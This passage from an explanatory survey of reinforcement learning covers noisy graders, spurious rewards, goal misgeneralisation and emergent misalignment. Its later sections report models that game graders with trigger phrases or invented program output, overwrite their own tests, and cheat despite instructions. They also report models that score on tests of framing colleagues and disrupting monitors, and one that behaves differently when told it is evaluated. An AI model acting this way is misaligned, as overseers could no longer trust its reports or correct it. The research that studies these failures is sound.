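A teacher can also demonstrate actions that the student cannot copy. A teacher that sees a hole steps over it at full speed. A student that cannot see the hole would do better to walk carefully everywhere, but the teacher never demonstrates this. *Learn to Teach* (Wu, Nal and colleagues, 2025) addresses the problem by training both policies at once. At each step, the simulator uses either the teacher's action or the student's, and the probability of using the student's rises from zero to 20% during training.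 Both policies learn from the combined experience, so the teacher also practises in situations that result from the student's mistakes. In simulation, the method needed half as many samples as training the two in sequence.

Wu and colleagues, who work mainly at Georgia Tech, tested the student on Digit, a two-legged robot with 20 motorised joints. It walked on more than 12 kinds of terrain, including gravel, slopes and stairs, without further training and without measuring the ground ahead. They also tested it with pushes, pulls, a carried load and a slippery floor. Georgia Tech (2026) reports that some of the surfaces were absent from training, and that the controller did better than the one from the robot's manufacturer. The published comparison shows one slippery surface and comes from the team that built the new controller. The list of terrains shows that the robot can cross them, but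 not how often it falls.

The teacher was only one reason for the success on Digit. The student also had an LSTM memory and trained with randomised observations, and Wu and colleagues say that a significant part of their work went into building an accurate model of the robot. A teacher cannot correct errors in the simulator. If the simulated sand behaves unlike any real sand, the teacher learns the wrong way to walk on it and teaches that to the student.

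### Where transfer works and where it fails

In these successes, the designers knew the main equations of motion and were unsure mostly about a limited set of numbers, such as masses, friction and delays. They could vary those numbers over ranges that probably included the true values. A simulated customer has no comparable list of unknown numbers, so the successes with robots are weak evidence that randomisation would work for an agent that deals with people.

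The robots also get fast feedback. The hand's policy chose new movements about 12 times a second from fresh measurements, so it could correct a slightly wrong prediction before the error grew. This may be why it tolerated some changes it had never trained on. Akkaya and colleagues put a rubber glove on the hand, tied some of its fingers together and poked the cube with a pen. The hand still completed several turns and flips, but they did not measure how much its performance dropped.

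Transfer was poorer where the simulator left something out altogether. The edge of the block sometimes caught in a screw hole on the real hand. The simulated hand had no screw holes, and changing the friction or mass settings could not produce them. The median number of successes with an eight-sided prism was 30 in simulation and 5 on the real hand, even after extra training with that shape. With a ball, the real hand never managed more than a few rotations in a row. Andrychowicz and colleagues suspect that this was also because of the screw holes, or because they had not varied any of the settings that govern rolling.

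Cutting poses a similar difficulty, because it is hard to predict how a material will respond to the blade. Newsbeast, a Greek news site, reports that researchers at Aston University and the University of Birmingham use AI to vary the conditions in simulations of handling and cutting materials. One possible use is recycling lithium batteries. The report gives no success rates on real materials.

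## Graders that make mistakes

A language model's grader can be wrong about answers, just as a simulator can be wrong about friction. A program that compares text may reject "0.5" because the answer key has "1/2", which is a false negative. A language model acting as the grader may accept a wrong answer because it opens with a confident phrase, which is a false positive. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of such errors and concluded that their rate matters less than whether the model being trained can learn to trigger them.

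### Random errors

A grader's error is random if it depends on nothing about the question or the answer except whether the answer is correct. Let the grader accept a correct answer with probability t and a wrong one with probability f. A model with a true accuracy of p then earns an average reward of

tp + f(1 − p) = f + (t − f)p

GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so the constant f has no effect on training. This leaves the true signal multiplied by J = t − f. If the grader accepts 80% of right answers (t = 0.8) and 30% of wrong ones (f = 0.3), J is 0.5. A model that is right 40% of the time then gets an average reward of 0.5, and one that is right 60% of the time gets 0.6. The gap is 0.1, where a perfect grader would give 0.2, so training still pushes in the right direction but half as strongly. At J = 0 the reward carries no information about correctness, and at a negative J it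 favours wrong answers.

These figures are realistic. In one measurement that Gupta and Joshi cite, a language model grading MATH-500 answers accepted 33.6% of the wrong ones and rejected 16.2% of the right ones, which makes J about 0.5. A rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of the right answers and accepted no wrong ones, so its J was about 0.9.

GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which weakens the signal further on hard questions. If the model answers a question correctly 5% of the time, a perfect grader gives right answers an advantage 4.6 higher than wrong ones in a large group. With t = 0.8 and f = 0.3, the average difference is only 1.1.

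Models can still learn a lot from a weak signal. Gupta and Joshi report that Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) inverted the rewards on 40% of the questions, so that J was 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B improved from 4.82% to 72.02% on MATH-500, compared with 75.85% after training with accurate rewards. With half the rewards inverted, J was zero and the model learned nothing. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30% inverted, even though J was 0.4 and the formula predicts just slower learning.

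The formula also doesn't determine the final score when training stops at a fixed point or includes a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Under those conditions, El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026) found that random grading errors lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. They had also turned off GRPO's clipping, and turning it back on recovered about 6 points in a short test.

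Two graders with the same J can also have different effects. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) trained models to write code at J = 0.3. The final score was 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 without errors. The standard deviation of the rewards may be part of the reason. When most answers are wrong, false positives increase it more than false negatives do, so GRPO divides the same signal by a larger number.

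### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

The same f of 0.3 can arise without randomness. Suppose the grader always accepts a blank answer and never accepts any other wrong one, and that 30% of the model's wrong answers are blank. At first the average reward is the same as before, and a model with 40% accuracy earns 0.5. But a model that always submits a blank earns 1.0, while one that answers every question correctly earns 0.8, so submitting blanks is the best policy. As training moves the model towards blanks, f rises from 0.3 to 1, and J falls from 0.5 to −0.2. An error rate measured before training therefore depends on both the grader and the starting model, and it can change as soon as the model does.

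In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), Egashira, Vero and colleagues added faults of this kind to an accurate grader for sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, with a variant of GRPO.

Systematic false negatives did little lasting harm. When the grader rejected correct answers that used a common format for formulas, the models stopped using that format and ended up about as accurate as models trained with an accurate grader. When it rejected correct answers in English, the model started answering in Chinese, according to Gupta and Joshi.

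False positives did more damage. One grader accepted answers that were close to the right one. By about step 50 it was accepting nearly every wrong answer the models gave, so the rewards within most groups were identical and learning stalled. Another grader accepted any answer containing a chosen word. Accuracy levelled off at 64.3% when the word was "Certainly" and fell to 0.6% when it was "python", compared with 85.6% under an accurate grader.

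A model can write "Certainly!" and then do the sum as usual, but the model rewarded for "python" learned to write a short program, which it could not run, and invent the output. For the sum above it gave −033.054, while the right answer is 79.637.

A grader with a lower error rate can be worse. Egashira and colleagues found that a grader whose errors fell unevenly around the true answer could cause a collapse, while a symmetric version that made strictly more errors caused only a plateau. This is probably because a model facing symmetric errors is safest aiming at the true answer, while lopsided errors reward it for aiming to one side.

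### When training finds the error

A model can learn to exploit a fault only if it sometimes triggers it. In the arithmetic experiments, the loss of accuracy tracked the product of how often the trigger appeared at the start and how far above average the answers containing it scored. The model did not exploit a fault that worked only half the time.

Gupta and Joshi collect cases with less artificial graders. In one, a language-model grader tended to approve answers that opened like reasoning, and 94.26% of the trained model's outputs became the words "Thought Process:". With another such grader, five of ten training runs collapsed, mostly into blank answers, which took over within about 170 steps. When researchers planted eight biases in a grader, models trained with it learned to exploit six, after 68 to 478 steps.

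Other grading faults were harmless. Incomplete tests for the MBPP programming problems accepted some wrong programs, which inflated the training reward but did not change accuracy on new problems. These false positives had not become more common after 800 training steps. Each gap in the tests is probably specific to one problem, so the model has no single trick it can reuse across problems.

Earlier training can make an exploit easier to find. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) let models overwrite the tests that graded them. Only two of eight models learned to do this from reinforcement learning alone. The researchers also prepared six models with worked examples, just 1.2% of which contained this cheating. Two of the six began to cheat within 100 steps.

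Occasional access to an accurate grader has limited benefit. In the arithmetic experiments, when an accurate grader was used at every tenth step, progress that would have plateaued was only delayed. Preventing a collapse required an accurate grader at every second step, and even then the models kept producing the trigger.

### Rewards from a coin toss

If a coin toss decides the reward, t equals f and J is zero, so a model should learn nothing. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found a large exception. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems with several kinds of reward. The model scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before this training.

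| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| A correct answer | 29.1 |
| The starting model's most common answer in 64 attempts | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

The wrong answers in the third row were ones the model gave most often, so they were at least plausible. With Llama and OLMo models, by contrast, random and incorrect rewards brought little improvement or lowered the score. This matters for the field because 44 of the 46 model-training studies in Gupta and Joshi's review used a model from the Qwen family.

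Part of the gain depends on how one measures the starting score. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu object that training should at least beat what the untrained model achieves with a good prompt. *Spurious Rewards*, a summary of the paper by the chip company Graphcore, puts that baseline at 64.3%. Against that figure, the random-reward model gained about 6.5 points and the correctly rewarded one about 14. In a follow-up post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, the original group reports that an irrelevant prompt improved the untrained model's MATH-500 result by 19.4%. Even a gain of 6.5 points still needs an explanation, since the random rewards contained no information about the answers.

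### Clipping and existing habits

Shao and colleagues noticed that Qwen2.5-Math-7B often reasons by writing Python code that it cannot run. Its answers were right 60.9% of the time when they included code and 28.0% when they didn't. Training with spurious rewards raised the share of answers with code from 65% to over 90%. If the two accuracies had stayed the same, a share of 90% would have raised the overall score to about 58%, and a share of 100% to 60.9%. The increase in code can therefore explain at most about half of the 21.4-point gain, unless answers of each type also became more accurate.

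A random reward does not favour code, so something else must have strengthened the habit. In a revision of February 2026, Shao and colleagues attribute this to clipping, which usually blocks further pushes in the same direction once a token's probability has risen or fallen by 20%. Random rewards push each token up as often as down, and these pushes cancel out unless clipping removes some of them. A token with a probability of 0.02 reaches its upper limit at 0.024, after which clipping removes upward pushes. A token with a probability of 0.85 cannot reach its upper limit, which would be 1.02, so clipping can remove only downward pushes from it. On balance such tokens become more probable, which strengthens whatever the model already does most.

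Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute this. In their runs with the same model, clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and they calculate that the unclipped part of the update is at least 17 times as large as the part that clipping contributes. That comparison is weak evidence, because the unclipped updates are random and mostly cancel over many steps, while a small bias accumulates. Their experiment is stronger evidence, because the model often improved under random rewards with clipping switched off, and its score sometimes fell with clipping on.

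### Test problems seen before

MATH-500 is old enough that its problems could be in models' training data. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60% of each problem and asked them to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word for 54.6% of the problems and answered 53.6% correctly despite the missing text. The figures for Llama-3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a newer set of problems, Qwen completed none word for word.

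The gains fit this explanation. Qwen could complete 20% of the AIME 2024 problems but none from AIME 2025. Random rewards raised its AIME 2024 score by 10.2 points, compared with 15.3 for correct rewards. On AIME 2025, correct rewards did clearly better than the other rewards, whose gains ranged from −0.4 to 4.5 points.

Wu and colleagues also generated new arithmetic problems and trained Qwen on them. Correct rewards brought steady improvement, random rewards brought unstable results with no reliable gain, and rewards for wrong answers quickly ruined performance. But the experiment changed both the training problems and the test, so it does not isolate the effect of memory. The memory explanation is also compatible with clipping, which Wu and colleagues think strengthens the memorised answers.

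In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of memorisation inside the models. During training with incorrect rewards, Qwen became better at predicting the MATH-500 answers but worse at predicting the full text of problem and answer. Llama and OLMo became worse at both. Yan and colleagues traced the retrieval of answers in Qwen mainly to layers 18 to 20, and could strengthen or suppress it by rescaling certain neurons there. However, they classified a problem as memorised if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, which assumes part of what they set out to show.

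Yan and colleagues found a small gain on LiveMathBench. The same questions improved under correct, incorrect and random rewards, and they suggest that the model had learned to set out its solutions better.

### The strength of the starting model

Chen and colleagues argue that random rewards help models that are already strong on the training problems. A Llama model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek's R1 rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps of random-reward training, before the run, which did not use clipping, broke down. The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B made no similar gain, although it may also have seen the test problems. This is some evidence that memorizing the test problems is not enough to produce a gain, but Shao and colleagues did find a slower gain with the same model. The Llama result does not rule out memorization, since Chen and colleagues acknowledge signs of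 contamination in both the base model and the teacher.

Their mathematical account is less convincing. In a group of 16 answers of which n are correct, random rewards reduce the correct answers' total advantage by an average of n(16 − n)/16, before division by the standard deviation. This loss is 4 when eight answers are correct and 1.75 when 14 are. But a perfect grader would give the correct answers exactly this total advantage, so random rewards leave them with none on average, however strong the model is. The formula may help explain why strong models fluctuate less, but not why they improve.

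Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) used random rewards as a measuring method in *Probe with Participation Trophies*. They prove that independent random rewards carry no information about which answers are correct, so any average gain has to come from the model and its prompts. They used these rewards to train saved versions of OLMo-2-7B from different points in its development, then tested the models on newly generated arithmetic word problems that they could not have memorised.

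An early version of the model gained almost nothing, even from correct rewards. A version from the end of the main training on general text started at 2.5% and gained an average of 79.5 points from correct rewards but 4.3 from random ones. A version from soon after the developers switched to a more selective data mixture started at 13.5% and gained an average of 26.8 points from random rewards. Half the runs produced almost all of that gain, ending between 59.0% and 77.5%.

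Mao and colleagues then trained the last two versions on the same answers with the same random rewards. The later version gained more on average, whichever version had written the answers. With the earlier version's answers, the later version gained 4.5 points and the earlier one 0.6. With the later version's answers, the gains were 13.7 and 2.9. The number of correct answers in each group was the same for both versions, so it cannot be the whole explanation.

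The instruction in the prompt also mattered. One version of the model's score rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5% when the questions were replaced with random tokens but the instruction to solve a mathematics problem was kept. The score never exceeded 23% when the instruction was removed too. Practice under the instruction may have made the model more likely to use a method it already had.

These gains are erratic. Across 12 versions from the later stage, the average effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and only three gained more than 10 points. The best run is also a poor guide, because choosing it by test score reintroduces information about the correct answers. Still, the OLMo results show that random rewards can sometimes help even when the model hasn't memorised the test problems. For Qwen on MATH-500, memorisation and the choice of prompt probably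 explain much of the gain, and researchers still disagree about the role of clipping.

### Crediting the reward

A model's score can rise after training even if the reward did not teach it the skill. A control run with random rewards gives a rough idea of how much the reward contributed. When Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained with correct rewards, its score on MATH-500 rose by 29.1 points, only 7.7 points more than with random rewards.

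The same caution applies to transfer between subjects. Qwen2.5-7B-Base gained 12 points on MATH-500 after training on knights-and-knaves puzzles, but learning logic may not explain all of that gain. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B could complete 21.2% of the MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each, and Shao and colleagues found that even rewarding wrong answers clearly improved its mathematics scores. Training on the same puzzles with random rewards, and again with rewards for format alone, would show how much of the 12-point gain depended on solving them.

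A model trained with a flawed reward can still learn something useful. Qwen2.5-7B became good at mathematics with 40% of its rewards inverted, and with meaningless rewards, half the OLMo runs became much better at new problems. To tell these cases apart, Gupta and Joshi recommend training more than one family of models, testing on problems published after the models' training data, and tracking accuracy with a trusted grader throughout, since the training reward can keep rising while accuracy falls.

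## Skills that transfer while the goal does not

Several goals can fit the same rewards, so a system can train under an accurate reward and still pursue the wrong goal elsewhere. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent in a simulated 3D world that has to visit coloured spheres in an order it does not know. During training, a second player often visited them in the right order, and the agent learned to follow it. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they instead replaced the second player with one that always chose a wrong sphere, the agent followed it skilfully around the obstacles and kept collecting penalties, even though it could observe them.

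The agent lost its skill when its view was turned upside down, which is a failure of capability. When it followed the bad guide, it kept its skill but used it for the wrong purpose, which is goal misgeneralisation. A skilled agent can do more harm this way than a helpless one. Standing still in this world usually scores about zero, while the agent that followed the bad guide scored far below that, and far below a random policy.

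### The coin and the keys

The best-known example comes from CoinRun, a game in which the agent starts at the left, avoids monsters and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps, with the coin always against the wall at the far right. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agents still ran competently to the end of the level and generally ignored the coin.

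An agent that ignores the coin will still pick it up fairly often, because the coin may lie in its path. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) found that a script that only moved or jumped to the right collected a randomly placed coin in 55.50% of levels, while an agent trained in the usual way did so in 59.13%. The agent's small advantage may come from avoiding monsters and pits. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with the coin invisible, and their agent's reward hardly changed.

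Adding a little variety of the right kind to training largely fixes the problem. In Langosco and colleagues' experiment, placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure. Shah and colleagues found that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level was enough for their agent to find coins anywhere. The amount needed depends on the misleading cue. In Abdel Sadek and colleagues' work, the mouse needed the cheese to be away from its usual corner in about 10% of mazes. When the misleading cue was a dish that usually lay in the same place as the cheese, separating the two in about 1% of mazes was enough.

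Langosco and colleagues also tested a maze game in which the agent earns reward for opening chests, and each chest uses up one key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, and the test mazes had twice as many keys as chests. Suppose a training maze has five keys and ten chests, and a test maze has ten keys and five chests. The agent can open at most five chests in either. Picking up every key is a good policy in the training maze because each one can open a chest, but five of the keys in the test maze are useless.

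The trained agents took detours to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. This reduced their discounted reward, because at the experiment's discount factor of 0.999, a chest opened 100 steps later is worth about 10% less. Some agents even spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the key icons in the corner of the screen, which showed the keys they were already carrying.

These agents still opened chests, so their failure was a matter of degree: they gave too much weight to something that was useful in training only as a means. Shah and colleagues found a similar fault in a game where agents collect apples and can pick up shields against monsters. Agents trained on 25-step episodes, when monsters were almost always around, kept collecting shields in longer episodes after the monsters were gone, but agents trained on 100-step episodes did not.

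### What counts as goal misgeneralisation

Langosco and colleagues define the failure by two conditions. The reward in the new setting must be low, and the agent's behaviour must look more like the pursuit of some goal than like a set of fixed reactions. To make the second condition precise, they compare two probabilities for the agent's path τ:

p_agent(τ) > p_device(τ)

The left side is the probability of the path if a system pursuing some goal produced it, averaged over possible goals. The right side is its probability if a simple rule such as "turn left at a wall" produced it, averaged over possible rules. The researchers computed both for paths on a 20 × 20 grid. For a path that went straight to where the target used to be, the goal-directed explanation was about 8 million times as probable. For a path that wandered randomly until it met a familiar route, the simple-rule explanation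 was more probable. However, the researchers wrote these paths themselves to illustrate each kind of failure, and they acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments.

Shah and colleagues define goal misgeneralisation for any learning system and add a condition about ability. It occurs in a new setting if the system is capable of achieving the intended goal there, but its behaviour does not achieve that goal and is consistent with some other goal. A system is capable of a task if developers can tune it to do the task well more quickly than they could train it from scratch. Its behaviour is consistent with a goal if it does the corresponding task well without tuning. The definition does not require the system to represent the goal internally or to want anything.

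The CoinRun agent may not meet the condition about ability. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, found signs that its network does not represent the coin, in which case the agent would have to learn to recognise coins before it could pursue them. But Shah and colleagues' condition concerns how quickly the agent can learn, and Armstrong and colleagues' results suggest that it can learn quickly. After another 100,000 steps of training, a two-thousandth of the original amount, their corrected agent collected the coin in 71.70% of levels. They did not train a new agent for the same 100,000 steps, so the comparison is incomplete.

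### When behaviour is evidence of a goal

Saying that an agent has a goal can imply more than its behaviour shows. "The agent wants to reach the right-hand end" and "the agent presses right unless something is in the way" both describe most CoinRun episodes. Attributing a goal is useful if it predicts what the agent will do in new situations, so a tester has to create situations where competing descriptions lead to different predictions. This means changing each possible target separately, and changing the obstacles and starting points so that the agent needs a new route to the same target.

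The CoinRun agent might have been heading for the wall at the end of the level or simply going right. Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable, and the agent went straight through it all 114 times it got there, which supports the second explanation. But the critic, the part of the network that estimates future reward, gave its highest values just before the agent passed through the wall. The critic and the part that chooses actions therefore seem to follow different cues, so it is doubtful that the agent as a whole had a single goal.

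An agent's apparent preference can depend on details of the test. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials, as if its goal had been yellow things rather than lines. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found that when the image was shrunk to the size the agent sees, the lines disappeared about half the time but the gems only about a fifth of the time. The agent may therefore have chosen the gem partly because it often couldn't see the line.

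They redrew the objects so that the agent could see both, simplified the maze and trained more than 1,000 agents. Most still chose a yellow gem over a red line, but many chose the line when it was green. A computer image stores separate values for red, green and blue, and yellow is a mixture of red and green. An agent can therefore learn to find a yellow line by either its red or its green component, and the choice between them is arbitrary. Agents that differed only in their random seed, which sets the network's initial weights and the training levels, developed different preferences.

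The colour component is only part of the explanation. The strength of an agent's preference for green lines over red ones accounted for 56% of the variation in its preference for the yellow gem over the red line. Of 512 agents trained to find a white line, only one was both highly skilled and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. Testing one trained agent is therefore weak evidence of what the same training would produce next time.

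Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that agents heading for one object stepped on an invisible second object by chance about 20% of the time, so reaching a chosen object first in 80% of trials was as strong a preference as the test could show. They measured skill separately, by the number of steps an agent took to reach either object. Without this measure, a tester could mistake an agent that navigates poorly for one with no preference. Trained agents needed about four steps and random ones about 96.

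### Attempts to correct the CoinRun agent

Moving the coin in training works only if the designers know that its position matters. Later researchers looked for methods that work without this knowledge.

Trinh and colleagues let the agent ask an expert for its next move when it was uncertain. The expert was a second agent trained on levels with randomly placed coins. Asking for help always improved the result. But when the agent asked based on how unsure it was of its next action, it mostly asked at the far right wall, after it had already missed the coin. Asking at random moments worked significantly better. Asking when its observations were unusual worked only about as well as asking at random.

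To see how much better a method could do, the researchers trained two helpers directly on the test levels to decide when to call the expert. One received the screen image and called the expert 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The other received only the agent's internal description of the screen. It called the expert less often when the coin was present (6.1%) than when it was absent (13.4%), and tended to call near ledges. This result is the main evidence that the agent's internal description leaves out the coin, though it might include the coin in a form the helper failed to use.

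Armstrong and colleagues instead tried to identify the goals that fit the training rewards. Their algorithm compared the training levels with the first 50 steps of play in each of 50 new levels, without seeing any rewards from the new levels. It produced two possible reward functions, one corresponding to reaching the right-hand end and the other to getting the coin. An agent trained on the average of the two collected 65.42% of the coins. Having a person choose between the two raised this to 71.70%.

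The paper presents this as a solution to the CoinRun problem, but the agent still missed the coin in 28% of levels. The paper gives no score for an agent trained directly on moved coins, so it is unclear how many of these misses a better method could prevent. The algorithm belongs to a company, Aligned AI, and the paper does not explain how it works. A person can choose the right reward function only if the algorithm generates it.

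In *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024) used a language model as the supervisor in a maze game where the cheese always lay in or near the upper right corner. After two-thirds of training, they gave GPT-4 Turbo examples of the agent's behaviour and asked what might go wrong. In 80% of queries, its answer identified that the agent could not tell the cheese from its location. The researchers then recorded the agent in mazes with the cheese in random places, had GPT-4 compare pairs of recordings, and trained a reward model on its choices. They used this reward model for the rest of training, in the original mazes.

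The ten versions tested differed in the size of the region where the cheese could appear. In seven of them, the agent found cheese in new places more often than an ordinarily trained one, and in the other three it did about as well. One of those three was the version in which the cheese never left the corner, so the same route still served both goals. The method also requires mazes in which the two goals conflict, although the agent never trains in them.

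### From exploiting a grader to other misbehaviour

In these games, the reward was correct but the training levels did not distinguish between goals. In a language model, this problem can be hard to tell apart from a faulty reward. OpenAI trained InstructGPT on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless, but the model gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery shop. Shah and colleagues suggest that it may have seen mostly innocent questions in training and learned to be informative whatever the question. However, OpenAI had told the people who rated its answers to put helpfulness first, so the training may have rewarded answers like this one.

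A model that exploits a faulty reward is doing what training taught it to do, and the habit of exploiting a grader could transfer to other environments. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), at Anthropic and Redwood Research, studied this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. Emergent misalignment occurs when narrow training leads a model to behave harmfully in unrelated situations. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) describes the original experiment and repeats it with open models at the UK AI Security Institute.

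In the original experiment, Anthropic's researchers first taught the models certain ways to cheat on coding tests, either by describing the exploits in the prompt or by continuing to train a base model on invented documents about them. In some versions, they mixed these documents with ordinary training text. They then gave the models that learned from documents a short warm-up on examples of coding work. Finally, they trained the models with reinforcement learning on coding tasks where the exploits worked.

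Models that discovered the exploits in this last stage later misbehaved in unrelated tests. The documents alone had not increased misbehaviour, which suggests the later training was responsible. But people outside Anthropic could not check whether the result depended on the company's model, Claude, or on its unpublished training methods.

### The same experiment with open models

Golechha and colleagues used two Olmo 3 models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, and two of OpenAI's GPT-OSS models, with 20 and 120 billion. They built coding environments with three exploitable flaws and trained the models with an algorithm related to GRPO. For the document route, they generated about 70,000 documents and did not mix them with other text. For the prompt route, they described the exploits but told the models not to use them. They also trained comparison models the same way with the exploits disabled.

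All four models learned to cheat by the prompt route in most runs, despite the instruction. By the document route, both Olmo models learned to cheat, but neither GPT-OSS model did. The team then gave the models six tests of misbehaviour, including Frame Colleague and Monitor Disruption, which are named after the misbehaviour they measure. The table shows the average and the two most striking results, in percent.

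| Route and model | Average of six tests | Frame Colleague | Monitor Disruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt, Olmo 7B | 4.0 | 18 | 1 |
| Prompt, Olmo 32B | 6.4 | 27 | 7 |
| Prompt, GPT-OSS 20B | 4.1 | 4 | 18 |
| Documents, Olmo 7B, first run | 12.8 | 65 | 4 |
| Documents, Olmo 7B, second run | 10.0 | 39 | 10 |
| Documents, Olmo 32B, first run | 6.3 | 25 | 9 |
| Documents, Olmo 32B, second run | 5.7 | 15 | 15 |

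The prompt rows come from a list of the runs with the most serious misbehaviour, so they overstate what a typical run produced. The highest average in the table, from the first Olmo 7B run, also depends heavily on one test, Frame Colleague, and would be 2.4% without it.

Olmo 32B misbehaved significantly more after the document route than after the same training with the exploits disabled. The result for Olmo 7B is less clear, because its comparison model also became slightly worse. The prompt route did little to increase misbehaviour in GPT-OSS 120B. When the team accidentally combined the two routes, all the models learned to cheat and the Olmo models gave some of the most extreme answers, but GPT-OSS 120B misbehaved significantly less than before. OpenAI had already finished training the GPT-OSS models, which may have made them more resistant, though they also differ from the Olmo models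 in other ways.

The scores are not directly comparable with Anthropic's. Golechha and colleagues found that the original graders sometimes counted gibberish or confusion from smaller models as misbehaviour, so they used a single stricter grader that required clear evidence of harmful intent. For most models, they also chose by hand which saved version to test, usually one from just after cheating had peaked.

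The team also tested inoculation prompting, which tells a model that cheating is allowed in order to stop the habit from spreading to other behaviour. In theory, a model with permission to use an exploit does not have to learn to break rules to earn the reward. The researchers trained Olmo 7B six times with different instructions, ranging from forbidding the exploits to asking for them. The model learned to cheat every time, and soonest when the prompt asked it to. But on Frame Colleague and Monitor Disruption, misbehaviour was highest with inoculation prompts, the opposite of the intended effect. Golechha and colleagues call this result less clear than MacDiarmid and colleagues' own, and with only one run per instruction, it is weak evidence against the method.

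### How far the result reaches

Neither experiment shows how often ordinary training would produce this kind of misbehaviour, because the researchers told the models about the exploits and made sure that the exploits worked. Golechha and colleagues also removed easy problems, which makes cheating more attractive because honest attempts succeed less often. They argue that telling models about exploits is realistic, since documents about reward hacking could easily enter a model's ordinary training data. That makes it plausible that a model would know about exploits, but to estimate that frequency, a developer would still need to know how many training environments have flaws that a model can find.

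The documents may also cause some of the misbehaviour themselves. In the open-model experiment, they increased misbehaviour in Olmo 32B and GPT-OSS 120B before any reinforcement learning, contrary to Anthropic's result. A high misbehaviour score at the end of training therefore does not show that learning to cheat caused the misbehaviour. The best evidence on this point is the comparison with training in which the exploits were disabled. When models were trained on the documents, this comparison gave a clear result for only one of the two that learned to cheat.

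It is also too early to say that these models acquired a general goal of causing harm. A model with such a goal should misbehave across many kinds of test, but the first Olmo 7B run scored 65% on Frame Colleague and only 4% on Monitor Disruption. A badly behaved Olmo 32B model also misbehaved less when told that it was being evaluated than when told to behave well. The effect was small, and the team tried this on only two models. If it holds up, a low score on a test that a model can recognise would be poor evidence that its habit of cheating was confined to the coding environment.

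## Tests that separate general skill from narrow competence

Suppose a language-model agent plays a text game called Storeroom, in which it finds coloured keys, unlocks doors and fetches an object. The instructions list the commands, such as "take" and "unlock", and state that a key opens doors of its own colour. Reinforcement learning on 500 levels raises the agent's success rate in the game from 20% to 85%. Its developer runs four tests of 200 episodes each, both before and after training.

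| Test | Before | After | Share of the original gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training levels | 20% | 85% | 100% |
| New levels | 20% | 82% | 95% |
| New levels with renamed commands | 20% | 40% | 31% |
| New levels where keys open doors of another colour | 20% | 22% | 3% |
| Kitchen, a related game about finding and fetching | 20% | 21% | 2% |

The instructions always give the current command names and the current key rule, so the agent has the information it needs.

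The agent scores 82% on new levels, which it could not do by memorising the old ones. With 200 episodes per score, chance alone can produce differences of 7 or 8 points, so the drop from 85% could be chance. Renaming the commands, with nothing else about the game changed, cuts the score to 40%, so the agent depends heavily on the exact words. But 40% is twice the starting score, so some of what it learned, perhaps to search every room before trying the doors, still helps after the renaming. When the key rule changes, the agent scores 22%, almost no better than before training, so it did not learn to read the rule and apply it. Its score of 21% in Kitchen rules out any large improvement in planning or following instructions that carries over to that game.

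The remaining explanation is that the agent learned a routine for Storeroom that works on any layout but depends on the colour rule and, in part, on the command words. This is narrow competence, although a developer who stopped testing after the second row would have called it general skill.

The agent may instead have reached only 22% because the new key rule makes the game too hard for any agent. The developer can check this by training a fresh agent on the changed game, as Witty and colleagues did with their edited versions of Amidar. If the fresh agent reaches 80%, the game is playable, so its difficulty doesn't explain the first agent's failure. If the fresh agent reaches only 25%, the developer can learn little about either agent from the test. Transcripts also help, since an agent that keeps carrying red keys to red doors is plainly following the old rule.

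### What each change can show

A test on held-out levels covers only what the level generator varies. Kirk and colleagues point out that in a purely generated environment, the main choice is whether to train on one level, a small set or the full range. If designers can control factors separately, they can make this choice for each factor. The Storeroom agent trained on many layouts but only one key rule and one set of command names, and its scores reflect that difference.

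Changing one factor at a time helps to locate a fault, but it can miss failures that occur only when several factors change together. An agent might cope with either renamed commands or a larger building but fail when both change. Ten factors give ten single changes to test and 45 pairs. Developers can test only the factors that someone has thought of.

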